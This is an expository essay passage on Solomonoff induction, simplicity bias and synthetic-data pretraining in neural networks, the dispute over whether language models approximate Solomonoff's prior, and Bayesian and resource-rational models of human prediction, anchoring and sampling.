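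This is the trade-off between length and fit that Solomonoff's theory describes, but with only two candidates, which the researchers chose. It also applies to what a network becomes during training, and the finished network doesn't necessarily weigh programs by length when it reads a new sequence.

Chris Mingard and his colleagues tested whether neural networks are biased toward certain functions before training. They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. If one of these functions is picked at random, its outputs will almost certainly look like coin tosses. But a network with random parameters surprisingly often computes a simple function, meaning one whose table of 128 outputs compresses well.

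The researchers could weaken the preference by making the random parameters larger, which makes the network's output more erratic. Networks that started this way were worse at filling in the rest of a simple function's table after training on part of it. By combining the original preference with the data, they could also predict fairly accurately which functions training would produce.

Random parameters here are like the coin-tossed programs in Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg's complaint that any bias is a bias towards simplicity in some code doesn't apply to the result, because the researchers chose the compression method without reference to the networks. Troiani and Murfet have since connected the two kinds of simplicity mathematically by proving that a geometric measure of a statistical model's complexity appears in an upper limit on Solomonoff's code length. The comparison fails on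 running time, because a network of this kind always takes the same small number of steps and so can't represent any function that has a short program but takes a long time to compute.

### Training on synthetic data

If Solomonoff's prior is useful for design, training on the output of random programs should help with real data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) used this argument to justify training a transformer on random data that had passed through random computations. The network could then predict several simple datasets it had never trained on, and larger networks did better.

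*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) replaces the random programs with programs that a neural network writes for a universal machine. Another network learns to predict their output. Neither is trained on natural data, yet the predicting network's loss on natural data fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power.

The most detailed results come from a prior that isn't universal. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, generated each training sequence from a small random network of 8 to 32 linked variables, some of which change slowly. They trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of this data. They then gave it real files, with its parameters fixed, and measured its average cost in bits per byte as it read:

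| Type of file | gzip | PPMd | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 2.40 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Piano music | 3.93 | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| DNA | 2.25 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
| Speech | 6.35 | 4.90 | 4.18 |

On Wikipedia articles in six languages, a neural network's code length fell from 8 bits per byte at the start to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes, depending on the language. Models trained on trillions of words predict Wikipedia better.

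As with Chinchilla, the table doesn't count the size of the network. But this network's description can be very short, because it was trained only on synthetic data. Someone with the code, the settings and the random seed could in principle generate that data again and rebuild the network. That would take about 2.7 × 10^20 arithmetic operations by the usual rule of thumb. Together, the code, settings and seed make a fairly short program that predicts many kinds of data well and does most of its computation before it makes any predictions.

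This result is weaker evidence for Solomonoff's prior. The researchers replaced the universal machine with a generator aimed at language-like data and chose its settings by checking how well the trained network did on real language. These choices built in some knowledge of language. A fair test of the universal prior would compare it with a specially designed prior, using the same amount of computation for each.

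Synthetic data may be most useful as a supplement. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained small versions of GPT-2 on abstract, rule-generated data before ordinary text and code. A small amount of this data improved the results, and adding more didn't reliably improve them further. This supports the idea that some useful skills don't depend on subject matter, but it doesn't require the rules to come from Solomonoff's theory.

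### The dispute over language models

In 2025 Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock proposed that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method. The same year, Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei made the stronger claim that minimising a language model's loss approximates Solomonoff's prior and that predicting the next token is an approximate form of Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that there is evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They point out that models with attention and long reasoning are moving towards general computation, and that successful designs have built in fewer and fewer assumptions.

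Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the connection. They argue mainly that a model minimises log loss by matching the probabilities in its training data, wherever those come from. For example, if all the training data were fair coin tosses, the best possible network would always give the next bit a probability of one half, even after a prompt of a thousand alternating bits, whereas Solomonoff's predictor would have learned the pattern long before. Minimising loss is therefore not enough, and any approximation to the universal prior has to come from the data and the network's design. According to Zenil and colleagues, Wan and Mei openly assume in their later version that the prior they construct is already close to Solomonoff's, which is much of what a critic would want them to prove.

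Zenil and colleagues also tested how well 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters predict streams of digits produced by a known class of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which only counts how often each symbol has occurred. By the regret bound, a mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.1 can lose at most 3.32 bits more than the rule does. After 24 symbols, the best model had lost 4.5 bits more than the rule, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the excess loss of the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits, while that of others kept growing.

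These results are stronger evidence against one particular mixture as a model of the networks than against Solomonoff induction in general. The limit of 3.32 bits comes from the weight of 0.1. On a universal machine where the counting rule takes 40 bits to write, the ideal predictor could lose up to 40 bits relative to that rule. Some of the models' loss also came from assigning probability to symbols that the programs never print, which is reasonable for a model trained on internet text, where a comma or a word often follows a string of digits. The models whose regret kept growing are better evidence for Zenil's side, because the ideal predictor's regret has a fixed limit, though 256 symbols may be too few to show that the models' regret has none.

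Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, identifies a gap in the argument for his own view. Solomonoff induction predicts one sequence, whereas a language model trains on a huge collection of separate texts and then predicts a new one. Joining the texts end to end doesn't quite solve the problem, because their order may create patterns that aren't in the texts. He proposes a mixture over all universal machines, in which each training text shifts weight towards the machines that assign it high probability. The average excess error per text shrinks to zero as the collection grows, and he proves that such mixtures are themselves Solomonoff predictors.

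On this account, training amounts to choosing a universal machine on which English and Python have short programs. That is plausible, but it makes the claim about language models harder to test. Sterkenburg's objection applies unless supporters name the machine, or at least limit the possibilities, before looking at the predictions.

Predictable sequences that look random by simple statistical measures provide a clearer test. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave their network four sequences of 0s and 1s, each of which a short program can print. In the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, each term depends in a simple way on the binary digits of its position, but the terms are uncorrelated with one another. The Kolakoski sequence lists the lengths of its own runs of equal symbols. The third sequence marks the prime numbers, and the fourth gives the binary digits of π.

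| Sequence | Cost per symbol using frequencies alone | Network after a million symbols | Ideal predictor in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin–Shapiro | 1 bit | 0.04 bits | 0 |
| Kolakoski | about 1 bit | 0.13 bits | 0 |
| Primes | 0.37 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| π | 1 bit | 1.00 bits | 0 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile with the view that such networks only learn frequencies, and the last row with the view that they are universal predictors. The network has no way of finding a program for π from the digits, even though such a program can print a million of them in about a second. The same test would be harder to run on a commercial language model. Unlike this network, it has trained on text and has probably seen all four sequences, so the experimenters would have to invent new ones.

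Researchers could construct sequences that fit both a short, slow program and a longer, faster one. A model that consistently preferred the fast program's continuation would be closer to the speed prior than to Solomonoff's prior.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zenil and colleagues accept that a language model may learn algorithmic patterns and carry out limited program-like procedures. They also exclude the newer systems Fable and Astra, which they regard as no longer purely statistical because these systems construct explicit models. A system that writes programs, runs them and keeps those that fit the data is closer to Solomonoff's idea than one that only predicts the next token. But it is limited by how long each program takes to finish, which his formula doesn't take into account.

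## People measured against the ideal

Psychologists were comparing people with exact Bayesian predictors long before anyone did the same with neural networks. The comparison is harder with people because researchers don't control what they have already learned. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a procedure called rational analysis. A researcher describes the problem people face and their environment, assumes as little as possible about the limits of their minds, and works out the best behaviour. She then compares this with what people do. If the two don't match, she revises her description of the problem and repeats the process.

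### Films, pharaohs and a wheel of fortune

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict, for example, how much a film will earn in total if it has taken $10 million so far. Each student made one prediction about each of five quantities.

The researchers calculated the ideal answers using priors from public records, including the takings of 5,302 films. They assumed that we are equally likely to hear about a film at any point on the way to its final total, so if that total is T, the probability of hearing any smaller figure is proportional to 1/T. The best guess is the median of the updated distribution, the figure that the true total is equally likely to be above or below.

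Films' total takings roughly follow a power law, in which a total of T has a probability proportional to T^(−γ) for some constant γ. If a film has taken t so far, the chance that its total will exceed T is then (t/T)^γ. That chance is one half when T is 2^(1/γ) times t. For real films the multiple is about 1.5, so the best guess is $60 million for a film that has taken $40 million and $9 million for one that has taken $6 million.

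The same rule would be absurd for life spans, since it would predict that a ten-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112. Life spans cluster around 75, so the best guess is about 75 for a man of 18 or 39, and slightly over 96 for a man of 96.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for film takings, film running times, life spans, poem lengths and the terms of members of Congress. Griffiths and Tenenbaum didn't adjust the model to fit these answers.

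The students' guesses about the reigns of pharaohs were too high. The ideal rule is to add a fixed number of years to the reign so far, which is 6.5 based on the historical record. The researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. Someone who believes this should add 12.4 years, which is close to what the first group added, so they had reasoned well from a false belief.

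Other errors are harder to excuse. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of United Nations members than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. An ideal Bayesian would ignore the wheel, because it provides no evidence about the United Nations. False beliefs about Africa can't explain the difference, since there is no reason to think the two groups held different ones.

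### The charge that Bayesian models fit anything

In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised much of this research for ignoring how the mind works. They compared it to behaviourism, which tried to explain what people do without referring to their thoughts. They also objected that modellers who can choose the hypotheses and the prior can fit almost any behaviour.

Suppose students had said that a pharaoh who had ruled for 11 years would rule for 30 in all. A modeller could make this the ideal answer by assuming that the students believed a typical reign lasts about 46 years. Griffiths and Tenenbaum avoided this problem by asking other students how long they thought a typical reign lasted. But when they asked how long a caller would stay on hold, they didn't know the true distribution of waiting times, so they chose the prior that best fitted the answers. The match in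 that case is not evidence that people predict waiting times well.

Even a model with an adjustable prior can fail to fit people's predictions. Under any prior in the family that fits the reigns of pharaohs, the ideal rule adds a fixed number of years to the figure given, so a modeller committed to that family could not fit students who multiplied every figure by 1.5.

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made similar criticisms in 2012, and Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They said specific Bayesian models are as easy to refute as any others. The general Bayesian approach can't be refuted, but neither can the general idea that the mind is a network of simple units. They also thought rival models have just as much freedom, but that it is less visible. For example, many neural network models of reading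 assume that the effect of a word's frequency grows with the logarithm of that frequency, because that fits the data.

Griffiths and colleagues largely agree with the critics about mechanism. They don't think people compute the ideal answers, since that would take far too much calculation. They compare their models to aerodynamics, which explains why wings have the shape they do without describing a bird's muscles. If people's behaviour matches the best solution to a problem, that may be why they behave as they do, and researchers can then look for a feasible method that produces the behaviour. One candidate is to remember past cases and give more weight to those that resemble the present one. For some problems, this approximates Bayesian inference without the person applying Bayes' rule.

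Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, questioned whether this modest position was the usual one. If it is, a good match between people and the ideal supports the ideal as a standard and as a clue to what thinking is for, but it isn't evidence that the formula describes how people think.

### Adding the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, change the ideal itself. They apply Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to people, with the brain as the machine that runs the program. For a single decision, the best method is

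h* = argmax(h) { E[value of the result of h] − E[cost of running h] }

where h ranges over the methods that a brain can carry out and E is the average over what might happen. The cost includes time and mental effort that the person could have spent on something else. Lieder (2020) treats this as a new definition of human rationality, on which a person can be rational and still make predictable mistakes.

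People don't have to solve the formula themselves, which would take more thought than most decisions are worth. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have already found good methods, many of them simple rules of thumb. Because evolution and learning have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths don't expect the methods to be perfect.

### When one sample is enough

The theory helps explain how a group's answers can match the ideal when few of its members' answers do. In a 1994 study, more than a hundred people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test objects. The proportion who put an object in each category was almost exactly the probability that an ideal Bayesian would calculate by averaging over all the possible rules. But few individuals answered as if they had averaged over the rules. Each seemed to have picked one or a few rules and applied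 them to all seven objects, and more people picked the more probable rules.

For films too, the median prediction was close to ideal, but individual guesses were spread out as if each student had thought of only a few films. The psychologist Michael Mozer and his colleagues found that two samples per person were enough to explain the data, and argued that this explanation was a different theory from the Bayesian one.

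In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how many samples a person should take if each one takes time. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might picture one way the traffic could be, with more likely situations coming to mind more often, and note which route would be faster. She does this k times and takes the route that was faster most often.

Suppose the bridge has a 70% chance of being faster. A driver with unlimited time always takes it and is right 70% of the time. A driver who uses one sample takes the bridge 70% of the time and the tunnel otherwise, so she is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). With three samples, this rises to 61%.

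To see the effect over many decisions, suppose that the probability in each new decision is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A right choice earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and each sample takes one second. The averages are then:

| Samples | Right choices | Points per hour if acting takes 5 seconds | Points per hour if acting takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
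| 1 | 66.7% | 200 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 180 | 43.6 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 154 | 44.1 |
| 25 | 74.1% | 58 | 31.5 |
| unlimited | 75% | 0 | 0 |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. When acting takes five seconds, a second or third sample isn't worth the extra time. Vul and colleagues found that, with these payoffs, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it can even be best not to think. Someone with 100 seconds who needs one second to act can make 100 guesses and expect to get 50 right. If she also thinks for a second before each choice, she has time for only 50 choices and would have to get them all right to match that score.

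The driver only needs to know which route to take, and that requires far fewer samples than learning what the probability is. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that one would need over 25,000 samples to be "morally certain" of the probability.

The calculation assumes that people can easily draw samples with the right probabilities, but drawing them may be the hardest part. Cooper built a Bayesian network from a logic puzzle. A single correct sample from that network, given that every clause is satisfied, would be a solution to the puzzle. For problems like that, drawing one sample could take longer than a lifetime. The model is more plausible for traffic and films, where people can remember examples.

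### Anchors and plans

Resource-rational analysis also offers an explanation of anchoring. Suppose someone's first guess is 40 points too low, and each round of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error. The first round removes 8 points, the second 6.4, and so on. If a point of error and a round of thought each cost $1, she should stop after ten rounds, when she is still about 4 points too low. If a round costs $4, she should stop after four, about 16 points too low. If thinking is free, she should continue until the error is negligible. The theory therefore predicts that people's answers will stay too close to their starting point, and that the error will be larger when time costs more.

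In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues reported two experiments that separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less from their starting number when the time penalty was higher, and more when the error penalty was higher, whether they had produced that number themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. A reasoner that could think without limit or penalty would have shown no bias toward the starting number in any of the conditions.

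These experiments are better evidence than a close fit to the wheel-of-fortune results would be, because the researchers changed the costs and predicted the direction of the effect. But the theory also needs to explain why Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring. Perhaps their participants knew too little about the United Nations for further thought to help.

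Planning experiments can reveal more of how people think. In 2022 Frederick Callaway and his colleagues asked people to choose routes through a map on which the rewards stayed hidden until they clicked on them. The clicks showed what each person considered and in what order. A planner with unlimited resources would look at every reward. The researchers calculated the best strategy when each look carries a penalty, and found that it changes with the layout of the rewards. People's strategies changed in broadly the same way, and no single rule of thumb fitted them all. People also departed systematically from the best strategy, which the researchers thought might be due to mental limits missing from their model.

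### Choosing the costs to fit

An opponent of the older Bayesian models could say that resource-rational analysis just gives the modeller another number to adjust. In the anchoring example, nearly any remaining error between 0 and 40 points is optimal for some cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths tell researchers to revise the assumed costs when predictions fail, but allow researchers who have made a reasonable attempt to model people's limits to stop revising even if large discrepancies remain. They describe resource rationality as a method for building models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

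The treatment of rare events shows how much freedom this leaves. People often give too much weight to extreme possibilities such as plane crashes. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that this may be a sensible use of limited time. Suppose a gamble wins $1 but has a one in a thousand chance of losing $10,000. On average it loses about $9. Someone who imagines five outcomes in proportion to their probabilities will miss the disaster 99.5% of the time and accept, so it may be better to think of extreme outcomes more often than they occur. But when people learn about a gamble by trying it repeatedly rather than reading a description, they tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. Psychologists often explain this by the small number of tries, which makes people unlikely to see the rare outcome. Small samples can therefore explain both errors, unless the modeller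 specifies in advance how people sample.

Measuring the cost of thinking separately makes the theory easier to refute. If someone in the anchoring example stops 16 points too low, we can infer that each round of thought costs her about $4. If we then double the penalty for errors, she should stop about 8 points too low. We can't adjust the theory again to fit her new answer, so the prediction can fail.

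Response times are another source of evidence. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and his colleagues at MIT found that, across seven kinds of reasoning problem, people took longer on the problems for which an AI reasoning model wrote more before answering. Before looking at people's choices, researchers could use such a model to estimate roughly how much thought a problem needs, but not how much people dislike the effort.

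Experimenters can also control how much reward people lose by taking longer. In one common task, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and try to earn as much as they can over repeated trials. Lieder and Griffiths report that people look at the dots for longer than they should to earn the most per second. In the table for drivers, this is like taking five samples when one is best, which reduces the score from 200 points an hour to 154. A modeller could explain the delay by assuming that people especially dislike mistakes, but would need separate evidence of that dislike.

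### People and Solomonoff's formula

None of these experiments uses Solomonoff's prior. The ideal answers about films come from the records of real films, so the students' success supports exact Bayesian prediction as a standard in that narrow setting, but it isn't evidence that people trust a hypothesis less when its program is longer. Researchers could test this in people, as well as in neural networks, with sequences that fit both a short, slow rule and a longer, faster one.

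Experimenters can also test whether people approach an ideal as their resources grow, since they can easily give people more time. The anchoring results support this for simple estimates. The sampling model implies that even perfectly resource-rational people won't always approach the ideal. For example, a driver who needs five seconds to act should use one sample per decision whether she has ten minutes or ten hours, so extra time lets her make more decisions without making any of them better.

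In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis objects to the usual order of design, in which researchers derive the answer that unlimited resources would give and then look for the best way to approximate it. For some problems the approximation is intractable too, and for others a rule that isn't Bayesian does better with the same resources. His running example is predicting a shopper's next step in a mall. The standard model considers every goal the shopper might have and updates its probabilities after each step. In a long corridor, predicting that the shopper will keep walking in the same direction might do almost as well with far less work. Davis recommends choosing a problem's representation together with the method for solving it, instead of taking the representation from the unlimited solution.
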